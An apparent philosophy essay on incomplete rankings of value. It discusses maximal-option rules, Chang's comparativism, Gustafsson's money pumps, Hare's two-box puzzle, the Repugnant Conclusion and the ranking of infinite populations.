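Dominance is easy to defend, but it settles few real choices. Suppose a new law would score 9 on security and 6.9 on privacy. Compared with Q, it gains six points of security and loses a tenth of a point of privacy. It doesn't dominate Q, so an official who rejects every exchange rate between security and privacy can't call it better, even though it scores far higher than Q at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Dominance also becomes rarer as the number of values grows, because a slightly lower score on any one of them prevents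 it.

The functions in a set can also represent different people's views, and then one option ranks above another if everyone agrees it is better. Sen mentions that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for abolishing slavery. Smith would probably have wanted a larger role for markets afterwards than Wollstonecraft would have thought ideal. They could agree that abolition was an improvement without agreeing on what the best society would be.

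### Is maximising still consequentialist?

The rule "choose a maximal option" is consequentialist on the usual definition, because the official considers only the ranking of outcomes. Here the official may choose either of two laws, just as if they were equally good.

Brown's narrower definition excludes the rule because it requires the right options to be the best ones in a complete ranking. Adding P+ to a choice between P and Q shows where the rule fails his conditions. When P and Q are the only options, both are right. Once P+ is available, P is wrong but Q is still right. Brown's dominance condition (which is unrelated to Pareto dominance) would then require P to be wrong in the original choice as well.

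Maximising fails the same condition as satisficing, but for a less troubling reason. P becomes wrong because something better than P has become available, while the relation between P and Q stays the same. If we adopt Brown's definition anyway, consequentialism requires a complete ranking, but only because he built completeness into the definition. The argument from consequentialism to commensurability therefore fails to show that a person who judges actions by their outcomes has to rank every pair of outcomes.

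### Does a justified choice need a positive comparison?

According to Chang's *Comparison and the justification of choice*, the conventional wisdom is that nobody can justify a choice between two options that can't be compared. Joseph Raz disagrees. He thinks reason eliminates some options and leaves others "rationally eligible", meaning that there is sufficient reason to choose any of them. If a banana and a pear are both eligible, you may choose either.

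Chang defends comparativism, the view that a choice is justified only by a positive relation between the options with respect to what matters in the choice. "Better" and "equally good" are positive relations, and so is parity. "Not worse" isn't, because it tells us only how two options don't relate, much as "not red" doesn't tell us what colour something is. This gives three different standards for choosing between P and Q:

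| How P and Q relate | Only a best option will do | Comparativism | Any maximal option will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Either | Either | Either |
| On a par | Neither | Either | Either |
| Incomparable | Neither | Neither | Either |

Vagueness and ignorance complicate all three standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if it is indeterminate how the options relate, it may also be indeterminate which choice is justified, and if we don't know how they relate, we may not know which choice is justified.

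In one of Chang's arguments for comparativism, the judge of a piano competition has to give first prize to the more talented of two players, Anastice and Beatrice. Anastice's delightful phrasing can't justify choosing her if Beatrice is more talented overall. Similarly, the fun of dinner out doesn't justify going if staying at home to mark papers would be much more fun. Chang concludes that a reason can justify a choice only because of how the options compare.

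But in both cases the reason fails because the other option is better. Someone who thinks maximal options are good enough can agree, since an option with a better alternative isn't maximal. The examples don't show that "it would be fun" also fails when the alternative is neither better nor equally good.

Chang (2012), in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, offers a more general argument, based on the principle that "justified choice is not a matter of default." The law covers only part of life, so brushing your teeth is legal simply because no law forbids it. But practical reason covers everything we do intentionally, so Chang argues that it can't permit an action merely by not forbidding it. Chang (2016), in *Comparativism*, also challenges the claim that a choice is rational as long as the chosen option is not worse than the others.

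This seems to underestimate what an option must do to be maximal. P has to survive a comparison with every alternative, which R fails to do, so P isn't permissible by default. The security P provides is also a positive reason to choose it. Practical reason could cover every choice and still permit any option that has good reasons in its favour and no better alternative.

Chang also appeals to what hard choices are like. She thinks that if two options are incomparable, we can only "plump" for one, or select it for no reason. But someone who chooses law over writing novels because she needs financial security seems to choose for a reason. Chang infers that such careers are comparable. Raz can instead infer from the same observation that people can have sufficient reason to choose between incomparable options. So the example favours Chang only if we already have grounds for comparativism.

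She has a better point against Raz's account of wanting. Raz says that once you want the banana, it would be irrational to choose the pear. If the want is a reason, this conflicts with his own arguments that wants are never reasons. If the reason is the banana's creaminess, we already counted that when we judged both fruits eligible, so we would be counting it twice. But the maximal rule implies only that you may choose either fruit, so a person can accept it without accepting Raz's account of wanting.

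Chang also objects that Raz seems to give ties and incomparability the same practical significance. In a single choice between P and Q, the official may choose either one, whether they are equally good or incomparable. But once P+ replaces P, the official must choose P+ if P and Q were equally good, and may still choose Q if they were incomparable.

Hsieh (2007) defends justified choice between incomparable options on grounds that he thinks comparativists can accept. He is reluctant to rely on a fourth relation such as parity because, he says, that would mean giving up the transitivity of "at least as good as", which many people would find unacceptable. We would have to give it up if options on a par each counted as at least as good as the other. P would then be at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as P+, but P is plainly not at least as good as P+. We can keep transitivity by treating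 parity as a relation in which neither option is at least as good as the other.

### Does the rule permit too much?

Critics may still complain that the official gets no help with the choice that matters most. It usually matters little how we break a tie, but P and Q affect everyone who owns a phone, and in very different ways. Sen accepts that reasoning alone can't tell us which maximal option to choose. That is a loss, but requiring a best option wouldn't help the official either, and it would forbid both laws.

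The rule can also seem to permit something terrible, such as Ashraf saving Nineveh and letting a thousand people die. But people who think he acted wrongly because saving the people was better disagree with his ranking. They can accept the rule and conclude that saving Nineveh wasn't maximal. Likewise, if an official allows an absurdly wide range of weights, the remedy is to think harder about the weights. Sen says that he isn't defending laziness about values.

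The compromise law is a harder case, because the ranking itself may be reasonable. Without the option of a coin toss, M is maximal among P, Q and M, but it doesn't rank first under any weight. If one of the official's weights is correct and she doesn't know which, by choosing M she passes a law that she knows isn't best.

A stricter rule would permit only options that come first on at least one acceptable weight. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a rule of this kind, which would exclude M but not P or Q. Yet an official who doesn't know the correct weight might sensibly choose M as a hedge. On the weights she accepts, M is never more than 0.8 points below the best law, while P and Q can each be a point below. If there is no correct weight, she has nothing to hedge against and would need a different reason for choosing M, such as a wish to avoid very low scores. She should then add a utility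 function that reflects that reason, such as the product of the two scores.

Under the maximal rule, earlier choices also do not constrain later ones, so an official could swap P+ for Q, and later Q for P, and end up with a worse law than she started with.

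## Incomplete rankings in repeated and risky choices

After an official has swapped P+ for Q and then Q for P, a lobbyist could offer to bring back P+ for a small fee. The official would have good reason to pay, since P+ is better than P. She would then be back where she started, but with less money.

Philosophers call this a money pump, and first used it against cyclic preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic whose dean offers three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but prefers the third to the first because it pays so much more. The dean charges $20 for each swap, so after three swaps the academic has the original contract again and is $60 poorer.

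Few people will ever meet such a dean, but Gustafsson argues that preferences are irrational if they would make someone who knew every offer in advance pay for something they could have kept for free.

The official is in a better position than the academic. He prefers each new contract to the one he holds, whereas she may refuse any swap between P+, Q and P that would hurt her. A lobbyist who gives her Q for P+ can't be sure that she will then take P. Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, so his main argument is aimed at an official who takes care to avoid it.

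### A pump that works on careful people

Suppose the official knows that if she gives up P+, she will next have to choose between P and Q. Giving it up could leave her with P, which is worse, and can't leave her with anything better. Gustafsson argues that she must therefore keep P+:

1. If she gives up P+ and then chooses P, she knowingly ends up with a worse version of something she could have kept. That sequence of choices is irrational.
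2. If a sequence of choices is irrational and the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. Choosing P over Q isn't irrational. P+ is no longer available, P is not worse than Q, and only the options still open to her matter.
4. So giving up P+ was irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does later. So giving up P+ is irrational even if she goes on to choose Q.

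We can call the result the precaution rule. It protects her from the simple pump, but the lobbyist can exploit it with a longer series of offers. Let P− be P with a privacy score of 1.5 instead of 2, and let Q− be Q with a score of 6.5 instead of 7. If security gets between 0.4 and 0.6 of the weight, every version of P is still incommensurable with every version of Q. The lobbyist announces four offers in advance, and the bargaining ends as soon as she accepts one.

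| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | P | She hears the second offer |
| Second | P− | She hears the third offer |
| Third | Q | She hears the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Q− | She keeps P+ |

She can plan by working backwards from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer, neither Q− nor P+ is better, so she might choose either.
- At the third, refusing could therefore leave her with Q−, which is worse than Q, or with P+, which is no better than Q. The precaution rule tells her to accept Q.
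- At the second, she is in effect choosing between P− and Q, and might choose either.
- At the first, refusing could leave her with P−, which is worse than P, or with Q, which is no better than P. The precaution rule tells her to accept P.

So she gives up P+ for P at the first offer, although she could have kept P+ by refusing all four. An official who ranked P+ and Q as equally good would avoid this. She would think P worse than Q, P− worse still, and Q− worse than P+, so she would refuse the first, second and fourth offers and finish with either P+ or Q.

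Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. He assumes that if preferences would force someone into irrationality in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, even where they would not have that effect. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether advanced AI agents would have to satisfy such requirements, stresses that money-pump arguments are not theorems. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem follows by logic alone, whereas a money-pump argument needs substantive assumptions, any of which could be false.

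### Letting the past count

Most of the criticism concerns the last part of step 3, the assumption that only the options still open to a person matter. Gustafsson calls this assumption Decision-Tree Separability.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Broome replies that someone who chooses a legal career over a musical one has also chosen it over every worse musical career. If one of those comes up later, she has already decided against it. She may still change her mind, but only if she repudiates her earlier choice. Broome accepts that she could then end up worse off than she might have been, but he doesn't think this is irrational. It would be puzzling only if she endorsed both choices at the same time.

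On this view, an official who chose Q over P+ can switch to P only by disowning that choice. But disowning a choice carries no penalty, so Broome's condition doesn't stop her from ending up with P when she could have had P+. It only ensures that she doesn't stand by two decisions that make no sense together. Broome in effect rejects step 1 for anyone who has sincerely changed her mind.

Hsieh's argument depends on features of careers. Succeeding in a career takes commitment, and someone who keeps switching between law and music has hardly chosen either. People also come to value the career they have chosen. After ten years in law, a lawyer may no longer value music as she did at twenty, and a slightly worse musical career would then be worse for her than staying in law.

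This is convincing for careers and marriages, but it doesn't apply to every choice. Broome doubts that choosing always creates value in this way, and swapping a picnic for an evening's bowling doesn't seem to create much. The four offers also involve no repeated switching, because the official accepts at most one. If she can escape a pump only by changing her preferences, Gustafsson will say that something was wrong with her original preferences.

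Chang distinguishes reasons that we find from reasons that we create. The security that P provides is a reason that we find. When two options are on a par, the reasons that we find don't settle the choice, and Chang thinks we can then create a new reason for one option by committing ourselves to it. An official who commits herself to Q has a reason to keep it that she didn't have before.

Her account explains why choosing a career can feel like deciding who to be. But it protects only people who commit themselves, and an official who picked Q because the meeting was running late hasn't done so. It also requires that an act of will can create a reason out of nothing. Gustafsson denies something close to this, since he thinks that merely having adopted a plan gives us no reason to stick to it.

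### Never taking less than one has passed up

An official could also adopt a policy of never taking anything worse than an option she has already passed up, as long as she has an alternative that isn't. If she has given up P+ for Q, she will then refuse to swap Q for P.

The policy also protects her from the four offers. If she reaches the last offer, she has already turned down Q, so she refuses Q− and keeps P+. If she reaches the second offer, she has already turned down P, so she refuses P−. At the first offer, she can therefore see that refusing will leave her with Q or P+. Neither is worse than P, and P+ is better, so she refuses.

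Memory isn't always enough. Suppose she starts with P and can swap it for Q, then Q for P+. If she refuses the first swap, she is stuck with P, although she never turned down anything better. A comment on *Why not subagents* discusses a version of the policy, the Caprice Rule, that also handles this case. Agents who follow the rule will make at least the first trade if they recognise that the second will be available.

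The exception for cases without an acceptable alternative matters too. If a court struck down Q and left only P and P−, both would be worse than the P+ she once passed up, so without the exception the policy would forbid her to choose either.

The policy's main drawback is that it makes choices depend on the past. Imagine two officials who both have Q in force and can both swap it for P. The first turned down P+ last year, while the second was never offered it. They have the same values and the same information, and each law would have the same effects from now on. Yet the policy forbids only the first official to swap, which a consequentialist should find odd.

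She could try to remove the oddity by ranking whole histories, with P ranked lower when it follows a missed chance of P+. Gustafsson objects that the missed chance is a sunk cost, which it is irrational to care about for its own sake. A better answer is that the policy leaves the ranking unchanged. Both officials may choose either law, and the policy only tells the first which one to choose. People with circular preferences can't give this answer. To avoid paying the dean, the academic would have to refuse a contract that he prefers, whereas the official never has to choose against her preferences.

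Gustafsson considers a similar approach, on which people follow their plans unless they prefer not to. He grants that it respects Decision-Tree Separability if following the plan is optional. But then the official is still permitted to take Q− at the fourth offer, so his five steps still require her to accept Q at the third, even if she is certain that she would turn down Q−. He admits that this may seem puzzling, but replies that the argument for the precaution rule does not depend on any assumption about what she expects to do.

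That reply is hard to accept. If she knows she won't take Q−, she has nothing to guard against, and a rule that makes her take precautions anyway looks mistaken. But to reject the rule and keep step 3, she has to deny one of the other assumptions, and the best candidate is step 2. She can say that a plan may be bad even though each choice in it is permissible by itself. Gustafsson objects that we act only at particular moments, so a requirement that nobody breaks at any moment can't guide anyone. But such a requirement can guide an official when she adopts a policy. She still has to accept that someone without a policy could knowingly end up with P instead of P+ and never choose irrationally.

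Completing her preferences also has a drawback, because she would have to fix a weight that she has no grounds for. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, add that finite minds can't keep preferences over infinitely many outcomes in good order. Gustafsson replies to this second objection that people need only a method for ranking whatever they come to compare, just as a calculator needs only a method for adding numbers and doesn't store the sum of every pair. But the official's difficulty is that her method doesn't rank P and Q.

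Even a successful money-pump argument would not show that P and Q are commensurable, because it concerns preferences, not value. An official who accepted it could give security and privacy equal weight for the rest of her career and still believe that other weights would have been just as defensible. Her preferences would then be complete even though the two laws were incommensurable.

### Hare's two boxes

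A second problem arises in a single choice, when the chooser doesn't know what her action will lead to. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, starts with someone who has no preference between two items and would still have none if either became slightly better. Suppose you are this person and the items are a painting and a piano. A coin toss decides which goes in the left box and which in the right. You don't see the result, but you do see a dollar go into the right box. You may take one box.

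Suppose two utility functions together represent your preferences. The painting scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, the piano scores 0 and 10, and the dollar adds 1 on each.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility, first function | Expected utility, second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right box | Painting and dollar (11, 1) | Piano and dollar (1, 11) | 6 | 6 |
| Left box | Piano (0, 10) | Painting (10, 0) | 5 | 5 |

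The right box has the higher expected utility on both functions, so it seems you should take it. But if the coin landed heads, you are choosing between the painting with a dollar and the piano, and you have no preference between those, because the first function favours one and the second favours the other. The same is true if it landed tails. So you know before choosing that you don't prefer the right box's contents to the left's, whichever way the coin fell.

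### The case for the dollar

Hare argues that the dollar is a reason to take the right box, and that you know of no reason to take the left one instead. He also compares the case with a simpler game that has only one box. The box contains either the painting or the piano, and you may take it with or without a dollar. Obviously you should take the dollar. You then have an even chance of getting the painting and a dollar or the piano and a dollar, just as you would with the right box. Refusing the dollar gives you the same chances as the left box. If only the chances of the outcomes matter, you should treat the two games alike.

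For these reasons, Hare leans towards a theory he calls prospectism. It permits an action if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one coherent way of completing your preferences. The dollar raises the expected utility of the right box on every completion, so under prospectism you must take it.

We can strengthen the argument with a third gamble, which gives you the painting on heads and the piano on tails. However the coin lands, the right box gives you the same item as this gamble plus a dollar, so the right box is better. The third gamble and the left box each give you an even chance of either item, so they seem equally good. By transitivity, the right box is then better than the left. Anyone who disagrees must either reject transitivity or deny that the third gamble and the left box are equally good.

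### The case for permitting either box

Hare also sees the attraction of the opposite view. You already know that if you could look inside the boxes, you would have no preference between them, so not knowing what is in them seems a poor reason to prefer one.

Bales and colleagues turn this thought into a principle they call Competitiveness. An action is permissible if, in every state the world might be in, its result is no worse than any alternative's. This extends the rule about maximal options to cases where people don't know what will happen. The left box passes the test, so you may take it. Miriam Schoenfield has defended a similar principle.

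They answer Hare's first argument with another story. Your house has burnt down, and a charity offers you one of two boxes. One contains a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and you have no preference between the vouchers. A coin toss decides which voucher goes in which box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes in the left box and a suit is added to each box. The right box also contains a dollar, however the coin lands. You would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than anything else on offer, because you could then dress comfortably at home and still impress your boss.

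You should clearly take the left-hand box, because only it could contain this combination. But if we list your reasons item by item, both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right-hand box has the dollar. Counting reasons Hare's way would therefore lead you to take the right-hand box, which is a mistake.

The story is a good objection to that argument, but it doesn't affect the comparison with the one-box game. The two charity boxes give you chances of different combinations, so a prospectist can also tell you to take the left box.

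Bales and colleagues object to the comparison because you should take the dollar in the one-box game whatever the odds, even if the painting goes into the box only when a die lands on six. But in Hare's game, prospectism permits either box if the painting goes into the right-hand box only on a six. The right box is ahead on both of the functions above only if its chance of holding the painting is between 45 and 55 per cent. If we allow every coherent completion, as prospectism does, the right box is ahead on all of them only if the odds are exactly even. Bales and colleagues think this shows that the one-box game gives prospectism little support.

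A prospectist can reasonably say that we should expect this. As the odds become more uneven, choosing a box becomes more like choosing between a painting and a piano, and an extra dollar doesn't settle that choice. In the one-box game you get the same item either way, so the odds make no difference.

If you may take either box, you must give up a principle that is at least as attractive. Bales and colleagues accept that Competitiveness is hard to combine with the idea that two actions are equally desirable if they give the same chances of the same outcomes. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody considers a related principle, that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. He argues that any plausible theory for people with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it includes this principle, which makes further money pumps possible.

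The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus in this debate, to which Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz have also contributed. *Hard Choices Made Harder* treats Hare's puzzle as the basis of an impossibility result, which shows that no theory can satisfy all of a set of conditions that are each plausible. The paper then develops another such result.

The answer may depend on why the painting and the piano are unranked. Suppose that one of the ordinary relations holds between them and you don't know which, or that "better" is vague. If the painting is at least as good as the piano, the right box has the better contents on heads. If it isn't, the piano is better, and the right box has the better contents on tails. So one of the two outcomes certainly makes the right box better, although you can't say which. The argument for permitting either box then loses its main premise,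 so it works only if the two items are truly incommensurable.

### Does the dollar force a complete ranking?

Someone with a complete ranking never faces Hare's puzzle, which a believer in completeness may count as support for her view. But a person can also solve the puzzle by comparing expected utilities under every utility function in her set and leaving the painting and the piano unranked. Dubra and colleagues' result shows that this is coherent. Such preferences are transitive, treat gambles with the same chances alike, and conflict only with Competitiveness.

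That conflict can involve much more than a dollar. When the official compared the compromise law, which leads to M, with a coin toss between P and Q, the toss had the higher expected utility on every weight she accepts. If she goes by expected utility, she must tell Parliament to toss the coin, although she knows that neither law that could result is better than the compromise.

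## Ranking whole populations and infinite worlds

A law on phone records leaves most of the world unchanged, but some choices affect how many people will ever live. To make those choices, a consequentialist has to rank entire worlds. Completeness is harder to defend for these rankings, and it may be impossible to achieve when worlds contain infinitely many people.

### The continuum argument

The Repugnant Conclusion is that for any world in which many people have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though all its members had lives barely worth living. Parfit (2016) discusses this claim, which he finds repugnant, in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*. A utilitarian who ranks worlds by total happiness has to accept the claim, because enough tiny amounts of happiness add up to more than any large amount.

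People who reject utilitarianism can reach the same conclusion from a milder idea, that enough extra people can outweigh a slight loss in everyone's quality of life. Imagine a series of 100 worlds, each with ten times as many people as the one before and a slightly lower quality of life. The quality scores only rank the lives from worse to better, and a life scored 0 would not be worth living.

| World | Quality of each life | Number of people |
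|---|---|---|
| World 100 | 100 | 10¹⁰ (ten billion) |
| World 99 | 99 | 10¹¹ |
| World 98 | 98 | 10¹² |
| … | … | … |
| World 1 | 1 | 10¹⁰⁹ |

The continuum argument then runs:

1. World 99 is better than World 100, because the gain in numbers outweighs the slight loss in quality.
2. For the same reason, World 98 is better than World 99, and so on down to World 1.
3. "Better than" is transitive.
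4. So World 1 is better than World 100.

Some philosophers accept the conclusion, and *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the repugnant conclusion* does too. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin give up transitivity instead. Anyone who does neither has to find a step in the series where the next world isn't better.

### How an unranked step breaks the chain

Suppose the faulty step is the one from World 51 to World 50. It is hard to believe that World 50 is worse, since it has ten times as many people and their lives are almost as good. The two worlds can't be equally good either, because adding a few people to World 50 would then make it better than World 51, and the argument could continue from that larger world.

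But Worlds 50 and 51 might be incommensurable. Parfit calls such worlds imprecisely equally good, Chang's *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* calls them on a par, and others call them incomparable. Any of these would stop the inference. World 1 is still better than World 50, and World 51 is still better than World 100. Betterness is still transitive, but because World 50 isn't better than World 51, we can't infer that World 1 is better than World 100.

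One break isn't enough for someone who also believes that World 100 is better than World 1. If the only break is between World 50 and World 51, then World 51 is better than World 100, which is better than World 1, which is better than World 50. By transitivity, World 51 is better than World 50, but we assumed that it wasn't. Chang takes this proof from Toby Handfield and concludes that there must be a zone of several breaks.

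Parfit thinks we may reject a premise if rejecting it is less implausible than accepting the conclusion, though he admits this is harder when an argument supports the premise. Suppose, for example, that *N* people live at well-being level 100. It would surely be better if they lived at 101 and a million times as many others lived at 95. It would seem better still if everyone in that larger population lived at 99, since there would be more well-being and it would be shared more equally. So the larger population at 99 would be better than *N* people at 100, and we can repeat the reasoning for ever larger populations at ever lower levels.

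Parfit replies that the last two populations are only imprecisely comparable, because the best lives fall from 101 to 99. He rightly grants that this isn't plausible in itself. A loss of two points for a tiny minority seems a poor reason to deny that a gain of four points for everyone else is an improvement. His defence rests almost entirely on how bad the Repugnant Conclusion is.

### Why the break has to persist

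Suppose that World 51 is on a par with World 50 if World 51 has 10⁶⁰ people, but better than World 50 if it has 10⁷⁰. We could then put the larger version of World 51 into the series, enlarge all the later worlds to match, and reach the Repugnant Conclusion. So a break in the series avoids that conclusion only if no increase in the later world's population would make it better than the earlier world.

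Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, call this radical incommensurability and regard it as a significant drawback. They discuss a series of pains that become milder and longer, but the problem is the same. It also arises on the view that it is indeterminate which of two neighbouring worlds is better, because the indeterminacy would also have to persist through every increase.

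Persistence fits badly with the usual examples of parity. Two careers may be on a par, but a large enough rise in salary makes one of them better. Chang's chaining argument also uses a series of small changes to get from a sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart to one who is on a par with him. If enough small changes can turn a clear ranking into parity, it is odd that adding trillions of good lives could never do the reverse.

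Chang accepts that parity doesn't usually persist, but thinks it does here because some facts about a situation "swamp" differences in quantity. She compares 65 years of excruciating torture with 70 years of slightly less excruciating torture. Either would leave the victim a shell of a person, so she thinks the extra five years don't make the second ordeal worse. Similarly, she holds that a world with a billion people living at subsistence level is on a par with one that has a hundred thousand more, or any larger number.

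This secures persistence, but most people would think five more years of torture at the same intensity obviously worse, whatever the first 65 had done to the victim. The view is also hard to reconcile with Chang's own argument that neighbouring worlds can't be incomparable, which treats a world as better if it has more people at the same quality of life. She allows exceptions to that rule, but they now have to include vast populations of the very sort the continuum argument is about.

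Chang mentions a simpler explanation from Rabinowicz, who analyses parity in terms of permissible preferences. It may be reasonable to care so much about quality that no number of extra lives could make up for a loss of it, and also reasonable to care more about numbers. If so, preferring either world stays permissible however large the later world becomes. This explains why parity persists while allowing that extra good lives add value, but it assumes that the uncompromising concern for quality is reasonable.

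### Can a complete ranking avoid the conclusion?

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that we can keep both transitivity and our dislike of World 1 without accepting incommensurability, because the continuum argument is invalid. Parfit's stated premise is that for any population, some larger one with a slightly lower quality of life would be better. The premise doesn't fix the size of the drop, so quality could fall from 100 to 99, then to 98.5, then to 98.25, and so on, with each world better than the last, without ever reaching 98.

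A complete ranking can have this property. For example, we could score each world by multiplying its quality of life by *n*/(*n* + 10¹⁰), where *n* is the number of people. The fraction gets closer to 1 as the population grows, but never reaches it.

| World | Score |
|---|---|
| World 100 | 50 |
| World 99 | 90 |
| World 98 | about 97.03 |
| World 97 | about 96.90 |

Parfit's premise holds because a world's score is always below its quality of life, so a larger population with a slightly lower quality of life can have a higher score. But no world at quality 50 or below can beat World 100. The scores rank every pair of worlds, without vagueness or incommensurability.

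The series in the earlier table needed a stronger premise, that every one-point loss can be outweighed. Broome shows that a premise of this strength is equivalent to the Repugnant Conclusion. He adds that we can't trust our intuitions to distinguish the stronger premise from the weaker one, since the two premises differ only in whether the size of the loss may depend on the population.

Broome is right that the argument doesn't prove that the ranking of populations is incomplete. But his solution requires a claim that Parfit wanted to avoid. On the scores above, World 97 is worse than World 98 and would remain worse with a trillion times as many people, because its score can't reach 97. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it is easier to accept that the larger of two such worlds isn't better than to accept that it is worse. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) try to make it easier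 still to accept that the larger world isn't better, by arguing that some worlds in the series are "almost better" than their predecessors, a relation that isn't transitive. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, offers vagueness as the most natural diagnosis of many such arguments. Broome thinks there is nothing uncomfortable about accepting that the larger world is worse. If he is wrong, incommensurability still has some appeal because it makes the break in the series less jarring, though the argument doesn't force us to accept it.

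### Adding up infinite worlds

If the universe is infinite, or if generations never come to an end, a world can contain infinitely many people. Compare a world in which everyone lives at level 2 with one in which the same people all live at level 1:

- 2, 2, 2, 2, …
- 1, 1, 1, 1, …

Both totals are infinite, so a utilitarian who ranks worlds by their totals cannot rank the first above the second, even though everyone is better off in the first.

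The obvious repair is the Pareto principle, which ranks one world above another containing the same people if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Most consequentialists also want to be impartial, so that it makes no difference who gets which level of well-being. These two demands conflict. Suppose that there are infinitely many people, with every odd-numbered person at level 1 and every even-numbered person at level 0. If person 2 rises to level 1, the Pareto principle implies that the world has improved. But the new world still has infinitely many people at each level, so we could have produced it by rearranging who gets what in the original. Impartiality therefore implies that the two worlds are equally good.

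Economists usually respond by weakening impartiality to finite impartiality, which requires only that a world keep the same value when finitely many people trade places. *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* explains how this differs from full impartiality. The weaker requirement removes the contradiction, since no finite number of trades turns the original world into the improved one. But Peter Diamond, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no utility function assigning real numbers to infinite worlds respects both finite impartiality and the Pareto principle.

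### Rankings that nobody can write down

Lexical priority also lacks a utility function, but the official could still apply it easily. Ranking infinite worlds is harder. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, considers rankings that are complete, transitive and finitely impartial and that respect the Pareto principle, and concludes that even if such a ranking exists, nobody can explicitly describe it.

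Coin tosses illustrate the source of the problem. Suppose each person's level in two worlds is set by separate coin tosses, one for each world, with heads giving 1 and tails 0. Suppose also that the first world has some definite probability of being better.

1. Letting finitely many people trade places in both worlds never changes how the worlds compare. By a standard theorem of probability, an event of this kind has a probability of either 0 or 1.
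2. We made both worlds in the same way, so each has the same probability of being the better one. They can't both be better, so that probability is 0.
3. The ranking is complete, so the two worlds are almost certain to be equally good. By transitivity, almost all worlds made in this way are equally good.
4. Among them are two that differ only in that person 1 is at level 0 in one and at level 1 in the other. By the Pareto principle the second is better, which contradicts step 3.

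So there is no such probability. Mathematicians need the axiom of choice to prove that sets without a definite probability exist. This axiom lets them assume infinitely many selections without giving a rule for making them. Zame therefore finds that no one can prove or disprove the existence of such a ranking from the axioms used in almost all of formal economics.

Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, give a counterexample to its first theorem but report that the remaining results, which form the paper's core, are unaffected. Lauwers also proved independently in 2010 that no one can construct such a ranking, and his *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (2014) credits the discovery to both Zame and that proof.

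Nobody can describe a complete ranking of infinite worlds that is impartial and respects the Pareto principle, so a minister can't use one to choose a policy. Any ranking she can use that meets those two conditions must leave some pairs of worlds unranked.

### How much of the ranking is missing?

The philosopher Amanda Askell has argued that incomparability between infinite worlds is widespread. We can see why by making impartiality somewhat stronger. Suppose that the comparison of two worlds depends only on how many people have each combination of levels in them, and not on who those people are. Number everybody, and let the following pattern repeat for every four people:

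| World | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Infinitely many people have each of the four combinations, and this remains true if we swap the labels J and K. So if J is at least as good as K, then K is also at least as good as J. Therefore, either J and K are equally good or neither is at least as good as the other.

Suppose J and K are equally good. Let J+ be J with one person in a third position raised from 0 to 1. There are still infinitely many people with each combination, so J+ and K must be equally good too. By transitivity, J+ and J are equally good. But J+ is better for one person and worse for no one. So J and K are not equally good, and neither is better.

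This is a version of the small-improvement argument in which general principles support the premises, so no one has to judge a hard case. It shows that J and K are incommensurable, but leaves open whether they are on a par. The result also holds for many other pairs of worlds. If coin flips decide everyone's levels in two worlds, all four combinations are practically certain to occur infinitely often, and the same proof applies.

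It even applies to some pairs of worlds where 999 people in every thousand are at level 1 in the first world and only one in every thousand is at that level in the second. That is very hard to accept, and a critic could reject the stronger form of impartiality for that reason. She would then have to explain what makes the first world better, given that both worlds contain the same infinite number of happy people and the same infinite number of unhappy people.

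### What a consequentialist can still do

If most available outcomes are incommensurable, hardly any action is right for a consequentialist who requires the best option. She could instead permit any maximal option, meaning one for which no alternative has a better outcome, but then hardly any action is wrong.

Some ordinary choices can still be ranked in an infinite world. Suppose that a lifeboat crew can save either five people or one, and that the choice affects nobody else. If the crew saves the one, finite impartiality implies that swapping her position with that of one of the five would make the outcome neither better nor worse. Saving the five is better than this swapped outcome for four people and worse for no one, so by the Pareto principle it is better than saving the one. But this argument works only if the effects of the choice end at some point. If the rescue changes who meets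 whom and who is born forever after, the two worlds won't contain the same people, and the Pareto principle no longer applies.

Economists have often preferred to discount the future. If each year's welfare counts for 1 per cent less than the previous year's, infinite streams of bounded welfare have finite totals, so the ranking is complete. But discounting favours people who live earlier. A person living 500 years from now counts about 1/150 as much as someone alive today. Lauwers says that discounting "puts future generations offside." Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) recall that Frank Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible, while Kenneth Arrow, perhaps reluctantly, accepted an argument by Tjalling Koopmans that no satisfactory ranking of infinite streams treats everyone equally. Discounting over time also doesn't help to rank worlds in which infinitely many people live at once.

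Another method is to count people in a fixed order and ask which world's running total stays ahead. This correctly ranks the world with 999 happy people in every thousand first, but verdicts can depend on the order. Suppose that odd-numbered people are happy in one world and even-numbered people in another. If we count two odd-numbered people for every even-numbered one, the first world's lead keeps growing. If we count two even-numbered people for every odd-numbered one, the second world's does. People scattered across an infinite universe, unlike generations, have no natural order.

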